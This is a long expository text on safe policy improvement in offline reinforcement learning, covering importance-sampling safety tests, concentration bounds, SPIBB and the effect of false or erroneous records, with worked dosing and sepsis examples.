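Any reinforcement learning algorithm could supply the candidate policy, but an ordinary one maximizes only estimated performance. It may choose a policy so different from πb that the safety data contain little evidence about it. Thomas and colleagues therefore search for a policy that is likely to pass the safety test.

For each policy it considers, the search uses the first part of the data to predict the lower bound the policy would get in the safety test, given the number of trajectories held out. If the predicted bound is high enough to pass, the policy's score is the WIS estimate of its performance. Otherwise, the score is the predicted bound. The search returns the policy with the highest score. In effect, this is the policy with the best estimated performance among those predicted to pass or, if none are, the one predicted to come closest.

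With few trajectories, the search tends to overfit, which means that it finds a policy that suits the accidents of the first part and then fails on the second. To limit this, the team mixed each new policy with the initial one, π₀:

mixed policy = λ × new policy + (1 − λ) × π₀

With λ = 0.5, an action that π₀ takes 40% of the time can have a probability between 20% and 70% under the new policy. The algorithm chooses λ by cross-validation. It repeatedly holds back a slice of the first part of the data, optimizes a policy on the rest and scores it on the slice. On mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, the version with an exact bound found an improvement with 900 trajectories, and cross-validation reduced this to 400.

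### Hoeffding's bound

The safety test now has n weighted returns from the held-out data, and their average estimates J(πe). It has to allow for the possibility that the average is too high by luck. The simplest way is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the lower bound

average − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where b is the largest possible weighted return. The true J(πe) is at least this large with probability 1 − δ, whatever the shape of the distribution. The amount subtracted shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many records.

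In the two-dose example, b = 4. With n = 1,500 and δ = 0.05, the test subtracts 4 × √(2.996/3,000), or about 0.126. In case A the average bound is 0.56 − 0.126 = 0.434, just below the required 0.44, so in a typical file the algorithm returns NSF and the patients keep the worse policy. Because the average bound is so close to the threshold, the result depends heavily on chance, and about 42% of files of this size would pass. The average bound reaches 0.44 at about 1,665 safety records, but a 90% chance of passing takes nearly 3,000. The safety data are four fifths of the file, so 1,665 safety records require a file of about 2,080 records.

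In case B the average bound is 0.44 − 0.126, or about 0.31, which is below the required 0.56, so the test correctly rejects πe. πe would pass by mistake only if the average weighted return exceeded its true value by about nine standard errors, so the real error rate is practically zero rather than 5%. Hoeffding's bound is this conservative because it must hold for every distribution between 0 and 4, and the actual one is much less spread out than the worst case.

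In practice, J(πb) is also an estimate, although these figures treat it as known. With 1,500 records, an estimated success rate of 44% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues used an estimate of the initial policy's performance as the minimum, so strictly the guarantee applied to that estimate rather than to the policy's true performance. A more careful user can require the candidate's lower confidence bound to exceed an upper confidence bound on J(πb), splitting δ between the two.

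### Ten decisions instead of one

Suppose each patient now receives ten doses and the return depends on the whole course. The weight is then a product of ten factors. If all ten doses are high, the weight is 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, so b is about a million. With 1,500 trajectories, Hoeffding's bound subtracts about 33,000 from an average that should lie between 0 and 1. Reducing this to 0.12 would take around 10¹⁴ trajectories.

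This problem comes partly from the bound, which allows for the possibility that weights near a million could turn up often, and partly from the data. Under πe, 68% of patients would receive at least eight high doses, compared with about one in 13,000 under πb. A file of 1,500 trajectories will usually contain none of these patients, although most of πe's performance depends on them.

Thomas shows the same effect in a four-by-four gridworld, where a program moves between squares for up to 100 steps. He used 500,000 trajectories from a policy that moved at random to evaluate a much better one. About 70% of the weighted returns were close to zero, while the largest was 68. Their average was 0.900, which matched the true value to three decimal places. But the largest possible weighted return was almost 10⁶⁰.

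Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it, since later decisions can't have affected it. The estimate is still unbiased and often varies less. Proposing smaller policy changes also reduces the spread. If πe gave the high dose 30% of the time instead of 80%, the factors would be 1.5 and 0.875, and the largest weight over ten decisions would be about 58. Hoeffding's bound would still subtract 1.8 with 1,500 trajectories. But the standard deviation of the weights would fall from about 360 to less than 1, so a bound that uses the actual spread could work.

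Small changes can also add up. Thomas and colleagues tested Daedalus, an incremental version of their algorithm that uses each accepted policy to collect new trajectories. Better policies produce trajectories that contain more evidence about even better ones. On mountain car, with approximate bounds and 200 trajectories, the one-shot algorithm reached an average return of about 0.6, while Daedalus reached between 0.7 and 0.86.

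The version that Thomas and colleagues recommend for practical use doesn't strictly follow the rule about fresh data, because it reuses old safety data in later tests. Those data have already influenced which policies the algorithm ran and therefore which new candidates it found. The researchers expect the resulting error to be small compared with how conservative the exact bound is, but they don't prove it.

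### The remedies of 2015

The first paper of 2015, *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, deals with the huge range by capping the weighted returns. Thomas and colleagues replace every weighted return X above a threshold c with c itself. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on J(πe). They then apply an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the variance in the sample:

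average of min(X, c) − 7c × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V × ln(2/δ) / n)

Here V is the sample variance of the capped returns. The range now appears only as c, and its term shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. If c is too large, the second term grows, and if it is too small, the cap removes too much of the average. The algorithm chooses c on a twentieth of the data and computes the bound on the rest, because the proof requires a threshold that doesn't depend on the data in the bound. Thomas notes that Bottou and colleagues had proposed a similar method in 2013, but it took its threshold from the same data, so its guarantee was only approximate. (Panacea, a later algorithm, caps the weights for another reason, to limit the influence of false records.)

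The team compared four bounds on 100,000 mountain car trajectories. The weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, and the largest possible was over a billion.

| Method | 95% lower bound on J(πe) |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein without a cap | −129,703 |
| Anderson, which uses the whole observed distribution | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein with a cap | 0.154 |

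The best value of c was around 100. With that cap, the term that contains the range comes to less than 0.01.

The other two remedies make the algorithm quasi-Seldonian. Student's t-test subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the average, about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample. The bootstrap estimates the distribution's shape from the data instead of assuming it. It creates 2,000 artificial datasets by sampling from the real one with replacement, computes the average of each, and takes the lower bound from the spread of these averages. The version used in 2015, BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), also adjusts for bias and skewness.

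Thomas and colleagues ran 100,000 trials to measure how often each method's 95% bound exceeded the true mean, using samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail. The capped bound made no errors. The t-test's error rate was below 5% with small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew, while BCa's stayed around 5% at every sample size. When Thomas repeated the study with a million trials and samples as small as five, BCa's error rate was slightly above 5%. BCa's error rate is therefore close to the intended δ but can exceed it.

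The gamma distribution is a mild test because its standard deviation was 71 and its mean 100. In the two-dose example, the weights over ten decisions have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 360. The t-test is conservative with data like these because a rare, huge value that raises the average also raises the standard error.

The t-test can fail badly in the opposite situation, when the rare event is a harm. Suppose a policy causes harm on 1% of days and the test uses 50 unweighted daily records from that policy. There is a 60% chance that none of the records shows harm. In that case, the sample variance is zero and the t-test's upper bound on the rate of harm is also zero, while Hoeffding's bound would be about 17%. A quasi-Seldonian test is therefore least trustworthy for rare and serious harms.

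Combining WIS with the bootstrap adds another source of error, which is WIS's bias towards J(πb). In Thomas's gridworld experiments, this combination gave the tightest bounds, but with few trajectories the bias caused far too many errors when πe was worse than πb. The bias matters less when the candidate has to beat J(πb), because an estimate biased towards J(πb) will seldom exceed it by much. But if the user sets a minimum below J(πb), a policy that falls short of that minimum could pass.

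### The advertising studies

The advertising simulation in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* shows how much data an exact bound needs when rewards are rare. Each trajectory had up to 20 decisions. The current policy earned 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the new one earned 0.086, about 12% more. The capped bound needed two million trajectories to show an improvement with 95% confidence, while Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day could collect two million trajectories in days, but a clinic could not realistically collect that many.

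Even with two million trajectories, the lower bound was only 0.077, and the paper concedes that so small a guaranteed gain might not cover the cost of switching. Three million more trajectories raised the bound to 0.0803. The team then ran the new policy for a million trajectories, which brought the bound to about 0.081. (The paper prints 0.81, evidently a slip, since the true value was 0.086.)

For his dissertation, Thomas ran a similar study with data from another company and trajectories of ten decisions. With 100,000 trajectories and per-decision weights, he obtained a lower bound of 0.447% on the new policy's click rate. The current policy's rate was 0.432%, and the new policy's true rate was about 0.496%. The two studies aren't directly comparable, but shorter trajectories keep the weights smaller, which is probably part of the reason this study needed less data.

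*High Confidence Policy Improvement* tested the complete algorithm, including the search for a candidate, on the gridworld, mountain car and an advertising simulator. The bootstrap version sometimes found improvements with as few as 50 trajectories. The t-test version needed more, and the exact version the most. Thomas and colleagues counted no harmful policies on the gridworld or in advertising, and fewer than 0.6% on mountain car. The advertising result is weak evidence because the team ran only ten trials, which could plausibly produce no errors even if each had a 25% chance of one.

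### Tighter bounds since 2015

Later work has tried to narrow the gap between exact bounds, which use data inefficiently, and approximate bounds, which can fail. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) addresses the case that matters most for a single patient, where there are too few records for the usual exact bounds to be very useful.

Which bound is tightest depends on the amount of data. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three bounds in simulations of walking and running robots. It uses trajectories from the policy under test, so it needs no weights. Hoeffding's bound was always looser than one based on the whole observed distribution. The distribution-based bound was often the tightest with few trajectories, and the empirical Bernstein bound tended to be the tightest with many.

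A different approach treats the records as a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and believes that J(πe) is greater than some value m. Before each record, the gambler stakes a fraction ν of the money. A weighted return of X then multiplies the money by

1 + ν × (X/m − 1)

If J(πe) is m or less, this factor is at most 1 on average, so the game is fair or unfavourable. In such a game, the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most one in 20. If the gambler reaches 20 dollars, the test can reject the hypothesis that J(πe) is m or less with 95% confidence. The lower bound on J(πe) is the largest m that the test rejects in this way. Because weighted returns are never negative, the method doesn't require knowing the largest possible weighted return.

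In the two-dose example, m is J(πb). In case A, m = 0.44 and a stake of 4% works well. A high-dose success raises the money by 32%, a low-dose success lowers it by about 2%, and a failure lowers it by 4%. The gambler typically reaches 20 dollars after about 575 records. In case B, m = 0.56 and the money shrinks by about 1% per record on average.

| Bound | Average bound in case A with 1,500 records | Records needed to reach 0.44 | Main assumption besides independent records |
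|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.434 | 1,665 | Known largest weighted return |
| Empirical Bernstein, no cap | 0.448 | About 1,350 | Known largest weighted return |
| Betting, with the best stake | About 0.48 | About 575 | No negative weighted returns |
| Student's t | 0.506 | About 310 | Normally distributed average |

The betting bound recovers much of the t-test's advantage and keeps an exact guarantee. The figures in the table are a little optimistic because they assume the best stake, which nobody knows in advance. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) handles this by dividing the money among several stakes and adding up the results, which requires some extra records. It uses the betting bound to decide whether a new policy is an improvement, and describes it as often tighter than an empirical Bernstein bound for skewed data such as importance-weighted returns. However, two of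 the paper's three theoretical results hold only for the Bernstein version.

Because the gambler's odds apply to the whole run of bets, a user can check a betting test every day and stop at the first pass. Doing this with Hoeffding's bound or the t-test would inflate the error rate, so the user must fix the number of records beforehand. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) builds bounds that allow daily checks for contextual bandits, which involve a single decision per episode, like the two-dose example. In its experiments, these bounds were not much wider than approximate ones that are valid for only one fixed sample size.

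*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) allows the behaviour policy to change during data collection and removes the need for a common upper limit on the weights. The 2021 work left open how wide its bounds could become. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) proves a limit on the width of its own betting bounds.

These methods allow repeated looks at one candidate, but risk still builds up over monthly updates because each update brings a new candidate.

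Other recent work tries to improve different parts of the procedure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 method that uses a logarithm to shrink large weights smoothly instead of cutting them off at a threshold. Its bounds remain valid when the user chooses among policies with the same data, which would remove one reason to split the data. *PERRY* (2025) gives two ways to compute confidence intervals from real records supplemented with synthetic ones.

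Most of the betting results apply to a single decision. The gambler's argument also works for longer trajectories, since it only requires weighted returns that are never negative and have the right average. But in the ten-dose example, a file of 1,500 trajectories would usually contain no patient with eight or more high doses. The gambler would lose a little on almost every record while waiting for a rare large win, so the test would return NSF whether the policy was good or bad.

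## Guarantees from a model of the environment

Importance sampling works poorly for long treatments because it relies on patients who received roughly the whole course that πe would give. An algorithm can avoid this requirement by estimating how the environment responds to each action in each state. It can then use evidence about the third dose from one patient and about the fourth from another. The estimates form a model, which the algorithm can use to calculate the performance of any policy.

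The simplest model is a table of counts. If the file has 50 records of an action in a state, and 30 of them lead to a certain next state, the estimated probability of reaching that next state is 60%. An ordinary algorithm then returns the policy that performs best in the model. This is risky where records are scarce. If a dangerous dose happened to work the only time anyone tried it, the model gives it a 100% success rate and the algorithm will choose it.

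### Comparing policies in every plausible model

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, replace the single model with a set of plausible ones. Each state-action pair gets an error allowance that shrinks with the square root of its number of records, and with probability 1 − δ the true environment lies in the set. The method seeks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over πb across all models in the set. Suppose an uncertain state adds either 10 or −10 to the return of every policy, and a new policy gains 1 point elsewhere. Evaluating the two policies separately would compare the new policy's worst case, −9, with πb's best case, 10, and reject the new policy. But the new policy is 1 point better in every plausible model, so the robust-regret method accepts it. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm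 can do it quickly in all cases. Petrik and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation that treats the model as exact for the actions πb takes, since these should have the most data. It did well in simulations of a website and of energy trading with a battery. Laroche and colleagues, who developed the method described next, object that if πb has some chance of taking every action, the approximation treats the whole model as exact.

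### Keeping the old policy where records are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) propose a simpler rule in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB). The user picks a threshold, N∧, and the algorithm counts the records of each state-action pair. If the count is below N∧, the new policy must give that action the same probability as πb does. The algorithm gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records. It then recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats until nothing changes.

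Laroche and colleagues illustrate one such step in a state with four actions:

| Action | Estimated value | Enough records? | πb | SPIBB | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | No | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Action 4 looks best, but it has too few records, so its probability stays at 20%. Action 3 is the best of the well-recorded actions, so it receives action 2's probability. The relaxed version may also lower the probability of a rarely recorded action, but never raise it. It did better in most of the team's experiments but has no safety proof.

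SPIBB has no final safety test and does not need to return NSF. If every count is too low, the new policy is πb. SPIBB can also improve the policy in one state and leave it unchanged in the others, whereas a safety test accepts or rejects the whole policy.

### What the bound promises

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy satisfies J(π) ≥ J(πb) − ζ, where

ζ = [4Vmax / (1 − γ)] × √((2 / N∧) × ln(2 × |S| × |A| × 2^|S| / δ)) − estimated gain

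Vmax is the largest possible size of the return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The estimated gain is the new policy's advantage over πb in the model. If this gain exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the bound guarantees a real improvement. Otherwise, the new policy may be worse than πb by up to ζ.

The first term is inversely proportional to the square root of the threshold and proportional to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter. Laroche and colleagues contrast this with importance sampling, where the amount of data required can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The factor 2^|S| appears because an action might lead to any state, so the proof has to cover every possible set of next states.

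Laroche and colleagues describe their guarantee as Bayesian, with the probability taken over the environments that could have produced the data. In the Seldonian inequality, the probability is over the data sets that one environment could produce. But the SPIBB proof uses δ in a bound on sampling error, so the result seems to hold in the Seldonian sense too.

The bound is too loose to be informative in the paper's main test, a grid of 25 squares with four actions, γ = 0.95 and a return between 0 and 1. With N∧ = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 128, so the proof permits a loss of more than 100 when the largest possible loss is 1. Reducing the first term to 0.1 would require about 33 million records for every state-action pair the algorithm may change.

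In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) proved a tighter bound for the same algorithm. Their proof treats a step with many possible outcomes as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient moved to state 1 and, if not, whether the patient moved to state 2. This removes the factor 2^|S|, so the required number of records per state-action pair grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. For 100 states, four actions, a permitted loss of 0.1 and δ = 0.1, their formula lowers the requirement from about 100 million records per pair to about 21 million. A second refinement lowers it further, but they concede that it stays above 10 million and is infeasible in practice.

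Users therefore choose N∧ by trial and error. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) works with a similar bound, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes N∧ as typically set by the user. This is weaker than a quasi-Seldonian test, which is at least designed for a chosen error rate δ, because a threshold of N∧ = 20 does not correspond to any particular error rate.

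The case for small thresholds is therefore experimental. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random data sets on the grid and measured the average performance of the worst 1% of the resulting policies. The ordinary model-based algorithm sometimes produced disastrous policies even from large data sets, because πb took some actions so rarely that a state-action pair might appear only once or twice. With N∧ = 20, SPIBB was safe and came close to the best possible policy on large data sets. When a random policy collected the data instead of πb, a case the proof does not cover, SPIBB was not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and data sets of 20 trajectories or fewer.

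Unlike importance sampling, SPIBB also needs a state that contains everything relevant to what happens next. A glucose reading alone is not enough, because two patients with the same reading may have eaten at different times. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) extends the method to partly hidden states. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves bounds for datasets that record the actions but not the probabilities with which πb chose them.

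### Several objectives at once

The original SPIBB protects only the return, so, like the early safety tests, it can accept a policy that raises the return but causes more hypoglycaemia. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) lets the user supply several rewards and a weight for each. The algorithm maximises the weighted total, but only among policies estimated to do at least as well as πb on each reward in every state.

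Their algorithm builds on *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which replaces the threshold with a budget, ε. The new policy may change the probability of any action, but changes to rarely recorded actions use up more of the budget. Satija and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, no objective falls by more than ε × Vmax/(1 − γ). With their γ of 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this bound permits a loss of ten times Vmax, so it is again no help at practical settings. Wienhöft and colleagues add that the soft version's theory relies on an assumption that rarely holds.

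The team tested the algorithm on 100 random ten-by-ten grids with a goal to reach and pits to avoid. A policy failed if it was worse than πb at either reaching the goal or avoiding the pits. An algorithm that maximised the weighted total failed often, however much data it had. Multi-Objective SPIBB and a version of the importance-sampling method that used a t-test both kept their failure rates below δ = 0.1. With a well-tuned ε, Multi-Objective SPIBB improved on πb more than the importance-sampling method did with the same data.

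A second experiment used hospital records of 20,954 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. The other deducted 10 points for each treatment with fewer than ten records in the patient's state.

| Method and user's priority | Estimated survival score | Penalty for rare treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
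| Weighted total only, survival | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB, survival | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Weighted total only, both equally | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB, both equally | 86.8 | 2.5 |

The constraints kept the use of rare treatments from doubling when the user cared only about survival, but made almost no difference when the user weighted both rewards equally. A survival score of 97.7 would mean that hardly anyone died, so the score more likely reflects unreliable estimates for rare treatments than a real improvement in survival. Satija and colleagues warn that the scores are only estimates and that the policies are not ready for use.

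The recommended treatments are more informative. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians usually gave no vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A policy trained only for survival recommended them in 562 of those states, while Multi-Objective SPIBB with equal weights recommended them in 93.

### A model inside a safety test

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* combines a model with a safety test. The user lists candidate policies for one agent and ways its teammates might behave. The algorithm uses part of the data to estimate the environment and to pick the most likely behaviour for each teammate. It then predicts how well each candidate meets the constraint and corrects the prediction using importance weights on the held-out data. As long as the probabilities under πb are known, the corrected estimate is right on average even if the model is wrong. A poor model therefore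 loosens the bound but does not invalidate it. The algorithm returns the best candidate that passes, or NSF if none does.

In the simplest test, three agents had to agree on their actions to advance along a chain of ten states. Choosing the candidate policy with the best estimated return violated the constraint in 10% to 25% of runs, while the new algorithm never violated it. With a t-test, the new algorithm returned a policy about a quarter of the time from 20 episodes. The same algorithm without the model rarely returned a policy.

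In a version of blackjack, the t-test version occasionally returned a bad policy when the file was very small. The largest test was a foraging game with over 31,000 state-action pairs, where the t-test version returned an acceptable policy in about 75% of runs with 10,000 episodes. It returned no bad policies in this game, but this is weak evidence because there were only about 30 runs per file size.

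### How false records get past the threshold

SPIBB's protection depends on the counts, and a copied or invented record adds as much to a count as a genuine one. In case B of the two-dose example, the high dose succeeds 40% of the time and the low dose 60%, and πb gives the high dose to 20% of patients. Suppose N∧ = 20 and the file has 50 patients in one state. Forty received the low dose, with 24 successes, and ten received the high dose.

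| File | High-dose records | Successes among them | High doses under the new policy | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky sample | 10 | 7 (70%) | 20% | 56% |
| Lucky sample, every record copied once | 20 | 14 (70%) | 100% | 40% |
| Typical sample | 10 | 4 (40%) | 20% | 56% |
| Typical sample plus ten invented successes | 20 | 14 (70%) | 100% | 40% |

In both clean files, the high dose has too few records, so SPIBB keeps πb. Copying the lucky file adds no information but doubles the count, so SPIBB now relies on the 70% success rate and gives everyone the worse dose. The threshold is meant to prevent this mistake, since a success rate of 70% or more has a 5.5% chance of occurring in ten genuine high-dose records but only a 0.65% chance in 20.

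Invented records can mislead the model without a lucky sample. For an action that nobody has ever tried, 20 of them are enough, and the model's estimate for that action then rests entirely on false data. The number needed does not grow with the size of the file, so a million genuine records of other actions offer no protection. If treatment has several steps, the damage can also spread, because the policy may choose earlier actions that lead to a state that falsely looks good. Invented failures can also cause harm by leading SPIBB to drop a rare but necessary treatment that πb would have kept.

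In the sepsis experiment, two false records would be enough to stop a treatment with eight genuine ones from counting as rare. A higher threshold requires more false records, but it also keeps πb in more places where a change would help. Methods that replace the threshold with an error allowance that shrinks gradually as records accumulate are also vulnerable to false records. Copying every record once shrinks each of Petrik and colleagues' allowances by 29%, and the true environment may then fall outside the set of plausible models.

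*Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) examines false records only in algorithms that have a safety test. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper asked about the methods of Petrik and Laroche, and guessed that these methods are "not robust at all" and that a counterexample should be easy to construct. The table above gives a counterexample for SPIBB. The later experiments by Wienhöft, Satija and their colleagues do not test the guess, because they add no false records. "Not robust at all" is probably too strong for actions with thousands of genuine records, where ten false ones barely change the estimate, but it is fair for actions with few or no genuine records.

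The same reviewer suggested that a model might help to identify false trajectories, because they would be inconsistent with the others. Knowing πb also helps, because it gives the expected proportion of each action. With the ten invented successes, 20 of the 60 records in the state are high doses, although πb should have produced about 12. An excess that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But an attacker could hide it by also inventing 40 low-dose records, and copying the whole file leaves the proportions unchanged. Detecting false records by comparing outcomes is even harder, because the most damaging ones concern actions with few genuine records for comparison.

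## What the proof assumes, and what recording errors do

A safety test depends on the data file in different ways from SPIBB, which uses counts to decide which actions to trust. The proof that the test accepts a worse policy with probability at most δ relies on eight premises, each supporting a particular step.

| Premise | Step that needs it | Effect if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The trajectories are independent | The confidence bound, which narrows as independent records accumulate | The bound is too narrow |
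| πb produced every trajectory, and its probability for each action taken is known | The importance weight, which has that probability in its denominator | The estimate is biased |
| The file gives states, actions and rewards as they happened | The weight (states and actions) and the return (rewards) | The estimate is usually biased |
| Returns stay within known limits | The rescaling to between 0 and 1, and b in Hoeffding's bound | The bound may be too narrow |
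| πe takes no action that πb never takes | The proof that the weighted average equals J(πe) | The estimate leaves out some of πe's trajectories |
| The future resembles the past | The use of old trajectories to judge later performance | The bound describes a situation that no longer exists |
| Candidate selection has not used the safety data | The single test at level δ | The error rate can exceed δ |
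| J(πb) is known, or a safe upper bound replaces it | The final comparison | The candidate has to beat the wrong number |

The assumption about the behaviour policy πb allows for more than one such policy. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues label each trajectory with the policy that produced it, so a dataset can combine trajectories from several policies if every label is correct.

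Records can easily fail to be independent when they all come from one patient. If an infection disturbs the patient's blood sugar for a week, those seven days may contain little more information than one day would. In the extreme case, all seven days of each week are identical, and a file of 1,500 days holds only about 214 independent records. Hoeffding's bound in the two-dose example should then subtract 0.33 instead of 0.126.

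Leaving out trajectories that πb never produces is safe only if returns can't be negative. A user's own measure of harm may break this condition, for example by scoring a harmful day as −1 and any other day as 0. A harmful trajectory that πb could never produce then counts as 0, the score for a harmless day, and the test may accept a dangerous policy. Adding 1 to every score fixes this, because 0 then stands for a harmful day. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) lists good coverage by the logging policy among the standard assumptions of offline evaluation.

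The mathematics is less of a worry. Thomas's web page, *Philip S. Thomas*, lists a 2022 paper with Yeager, Moss and Norrish, *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, from a conference on computer-assisted proof. A computer can check that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it can't check whether a hospital's data satisfies them.

### Errors in rewards, states and actions

*Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* uses intensive care as an example of how errors get into data. Researchers have trained a sepsis treatment policy on data from doctors' handwritten notes, which are hard for software to read. Errors in such data range from minor ones, such as a wrong height, to major ones, such as the wrong drug or the wrong patient's name. For the safety test, the size of individual errors matters less than whether they average out.

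Suppose the recorded return is R + e, where e is the error. The expected weighted return is then

E[w × (R + e)] = J(πe) + E[w × e]

If e averages zero for every kind of trajectory, the last term is zero and the estimate stays unbiased. Hoeffding's bound also holds if the recorded returns stay between 0 and 1. Such noise makes the estimate less precise but does not make the test unsafe.

Few real errors are this convenient. If the outcome is success or failure, a mistake can only lower the value of a success or raise the value of a failure. When clerks enter the opposite outcome for a random 10% of patients in case B (where the high dose is worse), the expected estimate for πe rises from 0.44 to 0.452 and the one for πb falls from 0.56 to 0.548. πb still ranks above πe because the error rate is the same for both doses. If staff instead record a third of the high-dose failures as successes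 and make no other mistakes, the high dose appears to work 60% of the time and the two policies look equally good.

Random error in a glucose meter also biases the insulin patient's score. The score penalises the squared distance from 108 mg/dL, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. With a typical error of 15 mg/dL, a minute at exactly 108 gets an average penalty of about 0.1 instead of zero. The error adds about 0.14 to the average penalty when blood sugar is well below the target, and about 0.07 when it is well above. A noisy meter therefore penalises a calculator that keeps the patient's blood sugar low more than one that keeps it high.

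A constant error in the returns can cancel if both policies are evaluated from the same records. If every return is 0.05 too high, the estimates for πb and πe both rise by 0.05 on average. But if J(πb) comes from another source, such as a published success rate, the error raises only the estimate for πe.

A wrong state does not cause an error in the weights if πb used the same wrong state. Thomas and colleagues note that their 2015 method also works with observations in place of states. When a calculator chooses a dose from a faulty glucose reading, its probability for that dose depends on the faulty reading. Later replacing that reading with a more accurate one could introduce an error into the weights, unless the file also stores the original probability.

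Whether a skipped injection counts as a recording error depends on how the action is defined. If the action is the dose the calculator recommended, the log is accurate, and the test estimates how πe would do for a patient who keeps skipping injections in the same way. If the action is the dose injected, the log is wrong because it records a dose the patient didn't take.

Errors in the recorded actions can badly distort the estimate because they give returns the wrong weight. In case B, a high-dose success counts 16 times as much as a low-dose success. If clerks record 10% of low-dose patients as high-dose, the expected estimate for πe rises from 0.44 to 0.62, which is above J(πb).

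### A wrong probability in the log

Now suppose that every dose and outcome in case B is correct, but the log gives πb's probability of a high dose as 0.1 instead of 0.2. A high-dose record then gets a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8 instead of 4, and a low-dose record gets 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, instead of 0.25. The expected estimate becomes

0.08 × 8 + 0.48 × 0.22 ≈ 0.75

where 0.08 and 0.48 are the shares of high-dose and low-dose successes in the file. The true J(πe) is 0.44, and the candidate has to reach 0.56. Hoeffding's bound, now with b = 8, gives these results:

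| Safety records | Average lower bound | Chance of accepting the worse policy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.31 | Under 1% |
| 1,500 | 0.49 | About 12% |
| 2,750 | 0.56 | About 50% |
| 5,000 | 0.61 | About 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.65 | Nearly 100% |

With 1,500 records, a typical file still leads to the right decision, but only because the bound is so loose, and the error rate is already more than twice the permitted 5%. With 5,000 records, the test nearly always accepts the worse policy. More data shrink the interval around 0.75 but do not move it towards 0.44, so a user who responds to an NSF result by collecting more of the same data makes the mistake more likely. A tighter bound also makes it more likely, because the test then needs fewer records to accept the worse policy.

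An error in the other direction makes the algorithm reject good policies. If the log gives the probability as 0.4 in case A, where the high dose is better, the expected estimate for πe falls from 0.56 to about 0.35. The required value is 0.44, so πe would almost never pass, even with unlimited data.

The error is easy to find in this example because correct weights average 1 and these average about 1.78. The file also contains twice as many high doses as it should according to the log. Weighted importance sampling would bring the estimate down to about 0.42, but it removes only the part of the error that is common to all trajectories, and it can't be used in an exact test.

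Longer treatments make the problem worse and harder to detect. The weight is a product with one factor per decision, so if each factor is 5% too large, the weight after 50 decisions is too large by a factor of 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11.5. Random errors do less harm. If each logged probability is equally likely to be 5% too high or 5% too low, independently of the others, the average weight is only about 13% too large after 50 decisions. The check on the average weight also stops working for longer treatments because the weights vary so much. In the ten-dose example, their standard deviation is about 360, so the average of 1,500 weights will usually be far from 1 even when the log is correct.

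### When nobody logged the probabilities

If πb was a person, or a program whose settings are lost, the analyst has to estimate its probabilities from the file. A doctor, for example, records the dose but not the probability of choosing it, such as 20% for the high dose. If all the patients are of one kind, the analyst can estimate the probabilities by counting how often πb chose each dose.

The estimate can be more accurate than one that uses the true probabilities. In the ten-record file from case A, five patients received the high dose (three successes) and five the low dose (two successes). The true probability of a high dose is 0.2, which led to an impossible IS estimate of 1.25. The observed frequency is 0.5, and using it corrects for the chance excess of high doses in this file. The weights become 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the estimate is (3 × 1.6 + 2 × 0.4)/10 = 0.56, which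 happens to be exactly right.

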